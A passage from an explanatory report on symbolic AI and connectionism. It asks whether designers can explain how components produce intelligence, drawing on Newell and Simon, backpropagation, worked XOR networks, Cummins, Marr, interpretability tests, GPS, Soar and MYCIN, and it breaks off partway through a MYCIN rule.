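# Symbolic AI and connectionism: can designers explain how the parts of a system produce intelligence?

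## Symbolic programs and neural networks

Symbolic AI and connectionism are the two main traditions in building intelligent machines. In symbolic AI, people write explicit symbols and the procedures that manipulate them. In connectionism, people build a network of simple units, and a training procedure sets the strengths of the connections between them. Deep learning, the technology behind today's language models and image recognisers, is a form of connectionism. The designer of a symbolic program chooses each component and can give a reason for each choice. The designer of a neural network chooses the arrangement of the units and the training procedure, but the components that produce the network's behaviour form during training, and the designer may have no idea what they are for.

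### Symbols, rules and search

The standard definition of a symbol comes from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the symbolic tradition. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1975), they described symbols as physical patterns that can occur inside larger structures called expressions. An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. An expression can also designate a process, which the system can then carry out. Newell and Simon proposed the physical symbol system hypothesis, that such a system has the "necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". They offered this as an empirical claim that evidence might refute.

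Many symbolic programs store what they know as production rules. A production rule pairs some conditions with an action: if these conditions hold, do this. A well-known teaching example is Zookeeper, a program from Patrick Winston's textbook *Artificial Intelligence* that identifies animals, and which a homework sheet, the University at Buffalo's *The Classic Zoo Keeper* (2004), later set students to rebuild. The rule file at MIT holds fifteen rules. Three of them, put into ordinary English, are enough to recognise a bird and do something with the result:

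- If the animal has feathers, then it is a bird.
- If the animal flies and lays eggs, then it is a bird.
- If the animal is a bird, does not fly, swims, and is black and white, then it is a penguin.

The file also describes an animal named Splashy, which has feathers, lays eggs, does not fly, swims, and is black and white. The feather rule applies, so the program adds "Splashy is a bird" to its list of facts. That fact completes the conditions of the penguin rule, so the program concludes that Splashy is a penguin. Programmers call this forward chaining. Anyone can follow the steps and say what each rule contributed.

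A reader can also find the mistakes. A butterfly flies and lays eggs, so the program would classify it as a bird. This may not have mattered to Winston, since zoos keep few butterflies. A less obvious mistake is in the ostrich rule, which requires that the animal's class "is a bird", whereas the feather rule records that the class "is bird". If the program matches patterns word for word, the extra "a" means the ostrich rule never applies. Sandy, a long-legged, long-necked animal in the same file that was presumably meant to be the ostrich, would then be identified as a penguin, because the file also lists Sandy as a swimmer.

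When the rules allow many steps and nobody knows which of them leads to a solution, symbolic programs use search. According to Newell and Simon, stating a problem means supplying a test for solutions and a generator of candidates, and solving it means generating a candidate that passes the test. In chess, checkmate is easy to recognise, but no one has a generator that produces only winning moves. A chess program therefore generates legal moves, the replies to them, and the replies to those, and rates the resulting positions by approximate measures. The number of candidates multiplies at every step, so the program needs heuristics, rules of thumb for deciding what to try next. Newell and Simon thought that intelligence in a system with limited resources consisted largely in making that choice well.

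### Units, weights and training

A unit in a neural network does only a simple calculation. It multiplies each number it receives by the weight of the connection it arrived on, then adds the products together with a constant called the bias. Its output depends on the total. A positive weight pushes the unit towards switching on, and a negative weight pushes it towards staying off. The things the network learns are stored in its weights and biases.

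A single unit can learn to recognise birds. Suppose it has three inputs, "has feathers", "flies" and "lays eggs", each either 1 or 0. The unit adds up its weighted inputs and a bias, which is treated as a weight on an input that is always 1. It outputs 1 (bird) if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. Every weight starts at zero, and the training examples are a robin, a penguin, a bat and a turtle. After each answer, the weights change by the delta rule, as given in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986). Each weight changes by the error (the target minus the output) multiplied by the input and by a constant step size, here 1. A wrong "no" therefore raises the weights on the inputs that were 1, a wrong "yes" lowers them, and a right answer leaves all the weights unchanged.

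| Pass | Animal | Total | Output | Target | Weights afterwards (feathers, flies, eggs) | Bias afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Robin | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Penguin | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Bat | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 0 |
| 1 | Turtle | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 | −1 |
| 2 | Robin | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2, 1, 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Penguin | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2, 1, 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Bat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2, 0, 1 | −1 |
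| 2 | Turtle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2, 0, 1 | −1 |

On a third pass the unit gets all four answers right and its weights stop changing. It sorts the animals correctly, although nobody wrote a rule for it. It rejects the butterfly that Winston's rule accepts.

The finished unit outputs "bird" exactly when the animal has feathers. Across all eight combinations of inputs, the total is at least 1 when feathers are present and never above zero when they are absent. The unit also has a weight of 1 on laying eggs, but this weight never changes the output, so it doesn't mean that egg-laying is mild evidence for a bird. The egg weight is left over from the order in which the animals appeared in training. If the turtle comes before the bat, training ends with a weight of 1 on flying and 0 on laying eggs, and the unit gives the same eight outputs. Checking every case to discover this is easy with three weights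 and a bias, but not with billions of weights.

Some tasks are beyond any single unit of this kind. The standard example is "exclusive or", where the output should be on only when exactly one of two inputs is on. Each input alone must be enough to switch the unit on, so both together also switch it on, when it should stay off. Adding a hidden unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. In a small network that Rumelhart and colleagues set up by hand, the hidden unit comes on only when both inputs are on, and its weight of −2 to the output unit then cancels the inputs' combined effect. A row of hidden units is called a hidden layer. The difficulty was finding a procedure that would produce useful hidden units when no one had worked out beforehand what they should detect.

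Backpropagation is such a procedure. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, defined the network's total error as

E = ½ Σ (y − d)²

where y is an output that the network actually gives, d is the output it ought to give, and the sum runs over all output units and all training examples. In a forward pass the units compute their outputs layer by layer. A backward pass then starts from the errors at the output and uses the chain rule of calculus to work out, for every weight in every layer, how E would change if that weight changed slightly. A hidden unit has no target of its own, so its share of the error comes from the units it feeds, in proportion to the connecting weights. Each weight then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

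Δw = −ε ∂E/∂w

where ε is a small constant. The whole cycle repeats, often thousands of times. The units need a smooth response for this to work, because an all-or-nothing unit like the one in the bird example jumps from 0 to 1 and gives the calculation no usable slope. Nothing in the procedure specifies what any hidden unit should represent.

In one of their demonstrations, the network had to decide whether a row of six binary inputs was symmetrical about its middle. After 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible patterns, it had learned to do this with only two hidden units. For each hidden unit, the weights on mirror-image inputs were equal in size and opposite in sign, so the weighted inputs from a symmetrical pattern added up to zero, both hidden units stayed off, and the output unit came on. The weights on each side of the middle were in the ratio 1:2:4, so no asymmetrical pattern could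 add up to zero. Rumelhart and colleagues could explain this network completely, but they worked out the explanation from the trained weights and had not designed the solution themselves.

Another of their networks learned facts about two family trees, one English and one Italian, with 24 people in all. It had to complete statements such as "Colin has aunt ...". Each person had a separate input unit, but the next layer had only six units to encode all 24. After training on 100 of the 104 facts, the network also got the other four right. One of the six units had come to distinguish English people from Italians, another encoded a person's generation, and another the branch of the family, although the inputs stated none of these things. The network therefore held each person as a pattern across several units, and each unit helped to encode many people. This is a distributed representation, whereas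 a local representation gives every item its own unit. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, noted that each connection in a distributed memory helps to store many patterns, so no one can point to the place where a particular item is kept.

The family-tree network was slightly less readable than this suggests. Although the network was small, its designers adjusted the training to make the weights easier to interpret. They shrank every weight by 0.2 per cent after each change, so that only weights that kept reducing the error stayed large.

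### From the Logic Theorist to deep learning

Both traditions go back to the 1950s. By 1956 Newell and Simon, with the programmer Cliff Shaw, had written the Logic Theorist, a symbolic program that proved theorems in elementary logic. In 1957–58 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, a simple neural network that learned to classify patterns. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, describe the rivalry in *Artificial Intelligence*, a 1988 issue of the journal *Daedalus* on the state of the field, and quote Rosenblatt. He observed that other researchers were asking what logical structure a system must have to show some property X. He preferred to ask what kind of system could evolve X, and he believed that "the second question can be solved without having an answer to the first." If he was right, a designer can produce an ability without being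 able to explain it.

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what networks without learned hidden layers can do. For example, such a network cannot tell whether a figure is all in one piece unless the network is extremely large. Many researchers took the book as a judgment on neural networks in general, and for more than a decade most of the money and students went to symbolic AI. Papert later wrote, in the same issue of Daedalus, that the book had shown much less than people supposed. Perceptrons were among the simplest networks anyone had proposed, with nothing hidden in them, and he and Minsky had known them well for years. Even so, Papert recalled, it sometimes took them years to prove or refute a single conjecture about what the machines could do.

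Symbolic AI had its commercial success with expert systems, which stored a specialist's knowledge as production rules. Then, in 1986, the two volumes of *Parallel Distributed Processing* revived connectionism. In the opening chapter, "The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing", McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton asked why people are smarter than machines. They gave "software" as the answer one might expect from artificial intelligence, but looked instead to the architecture of the brain. Papert was unimpressed, pointing out that one of the new networks had needed 2,232 repetitions to learn exclusive or, and that no theory showed the methods would still work on problems of realistic size.

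Neural networks did work, though they needed much larger machines. Deep learning, which means training networks with many hidden layers, took over after a striking result in image recognition in 2012. Danny Hillis had built a massively parallel computer in the 1980s, partly to run more artificial neurons. In Web of Stories' *AI and why I built the Connection Machine*, he estimates that it raised the possible number of neurons by a factor of about 10,000, but that a further factor of between a thousand and a million was still needed. He says the algorithms that finally succeeded were pretty much those people had imagined in the 1950s and 1960s. That is too generous to the early period, which had no generally used way of training hidden layers, but he is right that scale made a large difference. Hillis calls the result emergence, meaning that intelligence forms in a system of simple, replicated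 parts as it interacts with the world or undergoes training.

### The labels and the question

The computer scientist Ashok Goel, in *Looking back, looking ahead* (2021), calls the names of the two traditions misleading. He describes the symbolic school as committed to using knowledge in reasoning and learning, and says symbols have often just been a way of writing that knowledge down. He describes the connectionist school as committed to learning associations from large amounts of data with little prior knowledge, rather than to any particular network.

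The bird example supports Goel's point. If someone had worked out the four numbers on paper and typed them in, the network would be the same, but it would embody its designer's knowledge and its designer could explain it. For explanation, then, the difference between written and learned components matters more than the difference between rules and networks. Even so, the distinction between written and learned is not sharp. Goel adds that opponents of connectionism see plenty of prior knowledge in the choice of a network's structure and input features, even when connectionists see none. This report keeps the familiar names, as Goel does, because they are too well established to give up.

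Newell and Simon could say that their programs were not black boxes and that "we can open them up and look inside." This is literally true of a neural network too, since anyone with the file can read every weight. But the file does not explain what the weights contribute. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says of designers, "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge". The accompanying paper, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), acknowledges that "we still understand very little about how they work".

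Designers can misunderstand symbolic systems as well as neural networks. Someone who writes a rule knows what it was meant to do, but the ostrich rule shows that it may do something else. Hinton and colleagues similarly warned that people who wire a network by hand tend to think they understand its behaviour, but that this understanding "can often be illusory" if the behaviour depends on the whole pattern of interactions. So for both kinds of system, it is still an open question who, if anyone, can explain how the parts produce intelligence.

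## What counts as explaining a component's contribution

An explanation of a component's contribution connects something the component does with something the whole system can do. The philosopher Robert Cummins set out how such explanations work in *Functional Analysis* (1975). For example, the heart's pumping explains how an animal can circulate its blood. Earlier philosophers, including Carl Hempel and Ernest Nagel, had assumed that a part's function explains why the part is there, so that vertebrates have hearts because hearts circulate the blood. Cummins thought this was a mistake, and that why animals have hearts is a separate question.

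Cummins's clearest example is an assembly line. The line can make a product because each worker or machine on it can do a simpler task, and those tasks, done in a certain order, result in the product. He calls this kind of explanation the analytical strategy. It accounts for an ability of the whole by the simpler abilities of the parts and a "program", meaning any organisation that a flow chart could show. A worker on the line may also whistle, but whistling isn't the worker's function there, because it plays no part in explaining how the line makes the product.

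According to Cummins, a component x has the function of doing φ in a system s if x can do φ in s and an adequate analysis of some ability of s relies partly on x's being able to do φ. A component's function is therefore relative to the ability being analyzed. Pumping is the heart's function in an analysis of how the body transports food and oxygen, but making a thumping sound could also be a function if someone found a psychological ability that depended on the sound.

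A functional account of a component has to state which of the system's abilities it explains, what the component does, and how this combines with what the other components do to produce that ability. An account can meet these requirements and still be worthless. Saying that a unit in a bird recogniser "helps to recognise birds", for example, only restates the system's ability. According to Cummins, an analysis is more interesting the simpler the parts' abilities are than the ability they explain, the more they differ from it in kind, and the more that ability depends on how the parts are organised. Computing impressed him for this reason, since it offered a way to build up from storing ones and zeros to solving logic problems.

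### Marr's three levels

David Marr, who studied vision, arrived at a related view after some disappointment with neuroscience. Physiologists had found cells in the visual system that responded to hands. In *The Philosophy and the Approach* (1982), Marr pointed out that finding a hand-detector did not enable anyone to program one. He concluded that people need three levels of understanding to make sense of a system that processes information, and he illustrated the levels with a supermarket cash register.

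Marr's top level, computational theory, covers what the machine computes and why. A cash register adds, and Marr derived this from what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for two piles separately costs the same as paying for them together, and returning an item for a refund cancels its price. Together these conditions define addition, so a machine that multiplied the prices would be wrong for the task.

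The middle level consists of a representation and an algorithm. The register might use Arabic numerals, add the rightmost digits first and carry when a sum exceeds 9. The bottom level is the hardware. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the register's transistors. Danny Hillis, who built the Connection Machine, also helped make a Tinkertoy computer that played unbeatable tic-tac-toe. In an earlier working paper, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, Marr had counted four levels, placing the choice of mechanisms between algorithm and hardware.

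Cummins starts from an ability and takes it apart. Marr also asks why that ability is the right one for the task, which Cummins's scheme does not require. Marr thought the details of the parts would make little sense without an answer. He compared studying perception through neurons alone to "trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers", with no knowledge of aerodynamics.

The levels constrain one another only loosely. Many algorithms can compute the same thing, so a designer can know exactly what a system computes without knowing what its parts do.

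### A network that computes exclusive or

A network that computes exclusive or can be small enough to explain completely. Suppose it has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, and a designer has chosen every number in the network. A unit outputs 1 when it fires and 0 when it does not.

- Hidden unit h₁ fires if x₁ + x₂ > 0.5.
- Hidden unit h₂ fires if x₁ + x₂ > 1.5.
- The output unit fires if h₁ − h₂ > 0.5.

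There are only four possible inputs:

| x₁ | x₂ | x₁ + x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The designer can give a functional account of every part. The hidden units count how many inputs are on: h₁ fires when at least one is on, and h₂ fires when both are. The output unit subtracts h₂ from h₁, so it fires when exactly one input is on. In Marr's terms, exclusive or is the computation, counting and subtracting is the algorithm, and the hardware could be anything that compares a sum with a threshold.

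Rumelhart and colleagues could explain their hand-set network just as fully. Its one hidden unit does the same job as h₂, and it doesn't need h₁ because its inputs also connect directly to the output unit.

Now suppose that nobody chose the numbers, and that a training procedure ended with these instead:

- h₁ fires if 0.9x₁ − 1.3x₂ > 0.4.
- h₂ fires if 0.7x₁ − 0.8x₂ > −0.3.
- The output unit fires if 1.6h₁ − 1.1h₂ > −0.5.

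(A network trained by backpropagation would have smoother units, but thresholds keep the arithmetic short.)

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | 1.6h₁ − 1.1h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1.1 | 0 |

The outputs are the same as before, but these hidden units compare the two inputs instead of counting. h₁ fires only when x₁ is on without x₂. h₂ fires except when x₂ is on without x₁, so it signals that case by turning off. The output unit fires if h₁ is on or h₂ is off.

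Both networks use the same kind of unit, so the units cannot be what makes one harder to explain. The designer of the counting network could explain it before it ran, because they had chosen each number for a reason. Whoever trained the comparing network had nine numbers and no explanation until someone went through the cases. Even if training had produced the tidy thresholds 0.5 and 1.5, the trainer would still have had to work out what they were for. A designer who wanted a network that made comparisons could have chosen the untidy numbers on purpose and explained them immediately.

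The opacity therefore comes from how the weights arose. A network's size only makes it harder to work out what the parts do when no explanation already exists. A conventional computer can be just as opaque to someone who doesn't have its design. Marr remarked that a person who recorded from single elements inside a computer would be unlikely to find out what any of them was doing.

### Four things to know about a system

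The two networks separate four kinds of knowledge that the phrase "understanding how it works" tends to run together.

| What someone might know | Counting network | Comparing network, before anyone analyses it |
|---|---|---|
| What the parts are and how they operate | Three threshold units and nine numbers | Three threshold units and nine numbers |
| How the system was made | A designer chose the numbers | A training procedure adjusted the numbers |
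| What each part does in the task | h₁ fires for at least one input, h₂ for both | Unknown |
| Why those jobs together yield the ability | "At least one but not both" is exclusive or | Unknown |

The neuroscientist Jessica Thompson makes a similar division in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence* (2021). She argues that anyone who calls a neural network a black box must want some kind of knowledge beyond its parameters and should say which kind. She also distinguishes explaining a thing by the causes that led up to it from explaining it by the interaction of its parts. She thinks machine-learning research has mostly given the first kind of explanation, by showing how architectures, training objectives and learning procedures lead to an ability. A neuroscientist who asks how a network recognises a face may want to know what its units do, which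 a description of its training would not explain.

Knowing how a system was made can still be a clue to what its parts do. Cummins allowed that in an artefact, a part's function may explain why it is there, because the function is the designer's reason for including it. Even then, the designer included the part because they believed it would work, and that belief may be false. Cummins also imagined a stone that fell from a ruined building and stuck in a mosaic, where local people told the time by its shadow for centuries. The stone worked as a sundial although nobody had made it as one.

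McClamrock's *Functional Analysis and Etiology*, a reply to Cummins, argues that what a structure does can help cause it to be present, even if it evolved and nobody designed it. This seems to be true of trained weights. Backpropagation adjusts each weight according to its effect on the error, so a weight has its value partly because of what it does. But not every trained weight has a useful function. In the bird example, the leftover weight on laying eggs came from training and never changed an answer.

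Researchers can also know what a part does without seeing how this produces the ability. In 1969 Marr proposed that the cerebellum is a memory for learning movements, in which each cell of a certain type can learn more than 200 patterns. He later thought that something like this might be correct, but it was little help to anyone programming a mechanical arm. The theory suggested that a versatile arm would need a very large, simple memory at some point, but it did not explain why, or what the memory should contain.

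### Testing an account

A functional analysis can account for an ability and still be false of a particular system that has it. For example, "at least one but not both" is a good analysis of exclusive or, but it is false of the comparing network. Philosophers who think that explanations must describe real mechanisms raise this objection to Cummins. Thompson reports their view that a functional analysis by itself shows only how a system could possibly produce an ability, and that further work has to establish how it actually does. Defenders of functional explanation reply that it need not mention physical parts at all, and can be more general if it leaves them out. But the critics are right when the question is what h₂ does in this particular network.

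One test is ablation, disabling a component to see what changes. If h₂ in the counting network signals that both inputs are on, holding it at 0 should leave a network that fires whenever at least one input is on. It does, and the only new mistake occurs when both are on. If the same account were true of h₂ in the comparing network, holding it at 0 should give the same result. But that network then fires for every combination of inputs, even when both are off, so the account must be wrong there.

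The test works because the account implied a particular pattern of damage. Finding just some damage would not have been enough. A part may also be contributing even when no damage is found. For example, Cummins's left kidney removes waste from his blood, although he could manage without it as long as the right one worked.

Another test is whether an explanation predicts errors. Marr noted that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when they lack information or reach the limits of their performance. He and Tomaso Poggio had devised two algorithms for matching the images from the left and right eyes, one published in 1976 and the other in 1979. Experiments on human perception convinced them that the brain did not use the first and gave good evidence that it used something like the second. Their theory of what the brain was computing stayed the same.

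We can tell the two exclusive-or networks apart in the same way. Suppose a fault halves the input signals, so that when both inputs are on, each arrives as 0.5. The counting network adds them to get 1, the same total as one normal input, and wrongly fires. The comparing network finds no difference between them and correctly stays off. Anyone with a correct account of each network could have predicted these results.

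A third test is to build something. Marr thought that anyone who really knew how the brain detects edges should be able to program a computer to do it. People can now build systems by training them, without such knowledge, so a working system is no longer enough. The builder also has to change the design for a reason given in the explanation and predict the effect.

For example, if a designer connects a third input to both hidden units of the counting network, with a weight of 1, the account implies that the new network will fire when exactly one of the three inputs is on, and it does. If the designer makes the corresponding change to Rumelhart and colleagues' network, connecting the third input to both the hidden unit and the output unit, the new network also fires when all three inputs are on, because the inputs add up to 3 and the hidden unit subtracts only 2. The two original networks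 gave the same output for every possible input, but their designers would have needed different accounts to predict the effect of adding a third.

More than one account of how a network works can pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute exclusive or. The network was small enough for them to list every possible circuit, meaning a subset of the units and connections that runs from input to output. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's units as logic gates whose values always matched the units' activity, and found an average of 535.8 such readings per circuit.

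They also worked in the other direction, starting with a candidate algorithm and looking for units that might carry it out. To check a match, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change inside the network, and compared the outputs. Two different algorithms matched the network perfectly, each in several places.

These accounts conflict because they give different algorithms for the same behaviour or locate the same algorithm in different units. Such tests can therefore rule out some accounts, but they cannot show that any account that passes is uniquely correct. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could either accept this and ask only that an account let them predict or control the network, or require it to meet several complementary criteria. The first option might satisfy an engineer who only wants to fix a fault. It is less satisfactory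 for someone who asks what a particular unit is for, since two accounts that predict equally well can give different answers.

### Understanding and truth

In *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025), the philosopher Claus Beisbart lists five conditions for understanding why something happens. A person must have an explanation, it must be correct at least in its central respects, and the person must accept it, have some justification for accepting it, and be able to reason with it. Reasoning with it includes working out what would have happened if the facts had been slightly different. The designer of the counting network meets all five conditions after checking the four cases. An engineer who has only trained a network has no explanation, and so fails the first condition.

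Beisbart asks whether scientists who predict the weather with a neural network thereby understand the weather, rather than the network. He argues that they usually don't, because they cannot tell whether the network contains an explanation. Accurate predictions support the claim that the network correctly maps today's weather onto tomorrow's, but they do not show whether it has learned a law, a mechanism or something else.

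Beisbart considers an apparent exception, in which researchers trained a network on the orbits of the planets and recovered Newton's law of gravitation from it. But they had built the network around forces between pairs of bodies and assumed Newton's second and third laws. He calls this "explanation in, explanation out".

Philosophers disagree about whether understanding has to involve a true explanation. Thompson thinks it should aim at one. She notes that a person can fully understand a false theory, and that a true explanation would remain true even if nobody could follow it. Chirimuuta (2018), in *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, is more willing to separate understanding from truth. She adopts a test from physics: a theory is intelligible if scientists can see roughly what follows from it without doing the exact calculation. By this test, a simple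 but inaccurate model can give more understanding than a complicated one that predicts better. She argues that prediction and understanding have begun to diverge in neuroscience.

One of Chirimuuta's examples is a method for moving a cursor or a robotic arm with signals from the brain's motor cortex. The method, introduced in 1986, assumed that each neuron's firing varies in a simple way with the direction of the intended movement, and that the neurons' preferred directions are evenly spread. Chirimuuta reports that researchers now believe both assumptions are false. Even so, they used the method for nearly three decades, and it was easy to see how it was supposed to work. It did badly at reconstructing movements from old recordings, because the uneven spread of directions distorted the results. It did much better in live use, because the brain compensated for the distortion. The designers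 had a clear account of their system, but that account left out the brain's compensation, which was responsible for part of the system's success.

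## The account symbolic designers gave of their components

Designers of symbolic programs started from a theory of what intelligence requires, chose components to meet those requirements, and ran the program to see whether it behaved as they expected.

### The physical symbol system hypothesis

Newell and Simon proposed the most general theory of this kind, the physical symbol system hypothesis, which gave designers a kind of machine to build. They compared it to the germ theory of disease, which gave doctors a kind of cause to look for and stayed valuable even though many diseases turned out to have other causes.

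Newell and Simon claimed that symbol systems are "sufficient" for general intelligence, meaning that any large enough symbol system could be intelligent if someone organised it in the right way. They also claimed that symbol systems are "necessary", meaning that anything with general intelligence, including a person, would turn out on analysis to be a symbol system. Either claim could be false while the other is true. For example, a generally intelligent machine that was not a symbol system would show that symbol systems are not necessary, but they might still be sufficient.

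Newell and Simon supported sufficiency with programs that solved puzzles, played chess, drew up schedules and interpreted pictures. They supported necessity with the work of psychologists who had reproduced people's problem solving in symbolic programs. They also counted the lack of a specific rival as evidence, arguing that neither behaviourism nor Gestalt psychology had shown that its mechanisms could produce intelligent behaviour in complex tasks. This argument was the weakest part of their case, because a rival could still appear.

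The hypothesis required a system to have processes that create, change, copy and destroy expressions. A symbol had to be able to stand for any expression, and there had to be an expression for every process the system could carry out. An expression also had to last until something changed or deleted it. In 1956 Newell, Simon and Shaw had found a practical way to build symbols that stand for things, by letting a list in the computer's memory hold the addresses of other lists. Colleagues used to ask them which list finally held the data, but none did, because the symbols stood for other structures of symbols.

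These requirements don't specify what a program should do with its symbols. Newell and Simon denied that there was a single "intelligence principle" and added a second hypothesis, that symbol systems solve problems by heuristic search.

### The General Problem Solver

Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote the General Problem Solver (GPS) in the late 1950s. It was an early attempt to separate the general methods of problem solving from knowledge of a particular subject. Many of its mechanisms came from transcripts of people thinking aloud while they worked on a problem.

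GPS used means-ends analysis. It compared the current state with the goal state, picked a difference between them, and looked for an operator that reduced differences of that kind. If the operator did not yet apply, GPS set a subgoal of making it apply.

The teaching page *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* reproduces a trace of the program at work, from a book that Newell and Simon published in 1972. GPS has to turn the logical expression "R and (if not P then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". Three of its operators matter here:

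- **Swap** reverses the two sides of an "and" or an "or".
- **Negate** turns "A or B" into "not (not A and not B)", or the reverse.
- **Replace "if"** turns "if A then B" into "not A, or B", or the reverse.

| What GPS has | Difference from the target | Operator that works | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| R and (if not P then Q) | R is on the wrong side | Swap | (if not P then Q) and R |
| (if not P then Q) and R | The left part has "if" instead of "or" | Replace "if" | (P or Q) and R |
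| (P or Q) and R | P and Q are in the wrong order | Swap | (Q or P) and R |

GPS needed two attempts at the middle step. It tried Negate first, because Negate also changes the connecting word. But Negate works only on an "and" or an "or", and the left part of the expression was an "if". GPS therefore set up the subgoal of removing the "if", which was the problem it started with. It rejected this subgoal as no easier than the goal it came from, then tried the operator that worked.

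A designer could explain the function of every part of this process. GPS compares its current expression with the goal so that it can tell when to stop. The difference narrows the choice of operators, and the operator changes the expression. Subgoals let GPS use an operator whose conditions are not yet met. The designer could also predict what would go wrong if a part were removed. Without differences, GPS would have to try operators blindly, and without the check that rejected the circular subgoal, it could keep setting itself the same problem.

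However, the account covers only what happens after someone has prepared the problem. People supplied GPS with the differences to look for and the operators that reduce them. Newell and Simon acknowledged in their lecture that no one yet knew how a system could work out a suitable set of states and moves for a new situation. This gap is minor for a logic exercise, where the textbook supplies the rules, but in much of ordinary life, deciding what the problem is can be harder than solving it.

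### Soar

Soar was a later and more ambitious program in the same line. Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom (1987) described it as an architecture for general intelligence, meaning a structure that stays fixed while the system's knowledge grows. They wanted it to work on everything from routine jobs to very difficult open-ended problems, use whatever methods suited the task, and learn about every aspect of what it did.

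Soar treats each task as a search through a problem space, which consists of possible states and the operators that lead from one state to another. One of its test problems was the eight puzzle, in which eight numbered tiles sit on a three-by-three board with one gap. The states are arrangements of the tiles, and each operator slides a neighbouring tile into the gap. Routine work is also a search, but one in which the system has the knowledge to choose the right operator at every step. Laird and colleagues could therefore use the same organisation for solving puzzles and following procedures.

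Soar's working memory held the current goal, the position of the tiles and the available moves. Soar stored its long-term knowledge as production rules and checked their conditions against working memory. Laird and colleagues chose this single format for facts, methods and advice about which move to make. One advantage is that the same learning mechanism can add to all three.

The rules propose operators and supply preferences among them, and a fixed decision procedure then chooses one. A programmer can therefore add a new rule of thumb without rewriting the old ones.

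Sometimes the rules do not supply enough knowledge to make a decision. Suppose three tiles could slide into the gap and the rules don't determine which one should. This is an impasse, and Soar responds by setting up a subgoal, in this case to choose among the three moves. It can do this by trying each move on a representation of the board and checking whether a tile ends up where it belongs. A different impasse occurs when Soar has chosen an operator but lacks the knowledge to carry it out, and the subgoal is then to work out how. According to Laird and colleagues, any decision can become a problem in its own right in this way, and all of Soar's goals arise from impasses. A programmer therefore does not have to foresee where the system will get stuck.

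GPS had means-ends analysis built in, but in Soar it was one of more than a dozen general methods that Laird and colleagues had demonstrated, including hill climbing and depth-first search. They argued that these methods arise directly from the system's knowledge of the task, so the architecture does not need a separate component for each.

When Soar resolves an impasse, it saves the result as a new production rule. Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell (1985), in *Chunking in Soar*, called this chunking and proposed it as a general learning mechanism. The new rule's conditions are the features of the situation that the result depended on. In the eight puzzle, for example, Soar might learn to prefer a move that puts a tile straight into its final place. It can then choose such a move without an impasse. Because a gap in any kind of knowledge produces a subgoal, and chunking learns from subgoals, Soar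 can learn how to carry out an operator as well as which one to choose.

The rules that Soar learns have the same form as the rules that people write, so a reader can see which conditions trigger a learned rule and what it then does. This is evidence that learning need not make a system opaque. A readable rule can still be wrong. For example, moving a tile into its final place can be a mistake if the tile has to move again to let another one past. Laird and colleagues reported that Soar sometimes learned rules that were too general, and that it could not yet recover from such errors.

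By 1987 Laird and colleagues had tested Soar on many small puzzles and on parts of some larger systems. The most substantial was R1, a program with 3,300 rules that Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure its computers. The Soar version did about a quarter of what R1 did. Soar could not plan deliberately, acquire new tasks automatically, create new representations or interact with an outside environment. Laird and colleagues admitted that any of these abilities might force a change in the architecture, but they expected to add most of them without major extensions.

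By 2022 Soar had much more structure. The additions listed in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022) include reinforcement learning, a semantic memory for general facts, an episodic memory for past experiences, and a system for spatial and visual information. Soar's designers had therefore given up keeping all long-term knowledge in production rules. They still took inspiration from the human mind and still aimed at what Newell had called a unified theory of cognition. The designers gave reasons for the new components too, but the additions also show that the earlier account of what a general intelligence needs was incomplete.

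The psychologist John Anderson developed a related family of systems to explain human behaviour. In *Problem Solving and Learning*, Anderson (1993) accepted means-ends problem solving as a general description of how human thought is organised, but argued that it could not by itself explain why people's performance varies or improves with practice. His ACT* theory therefore gave its components a strength, which accounted for both. Anderson later developed ACT* into ACT-R, which is one of the best-known cognitive architectures alongside Soar. In these theories, a component is justified only if it helps explain what people do, including their mistakes, which is a stricter requirement than helping a program finish its task.

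### MYCIN's rules and certainty factors

The medical program MYCIN allows a closer look at whether explicit components did what their designers intended. Edward Shortliffe and his colleagues at Stanford developed it in the 1970s to advise doctors on treating infections. It started with infections of the blood and later covered meningitis, by which time it had about 500 rules. One of them, Rule 543, reads as follows in slightly simplified English:

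- If the infection is meningitis,
- and only circumstantial evidence is available,
- and the infection is bacterial,
- and the patient is receiving corticosteroids,
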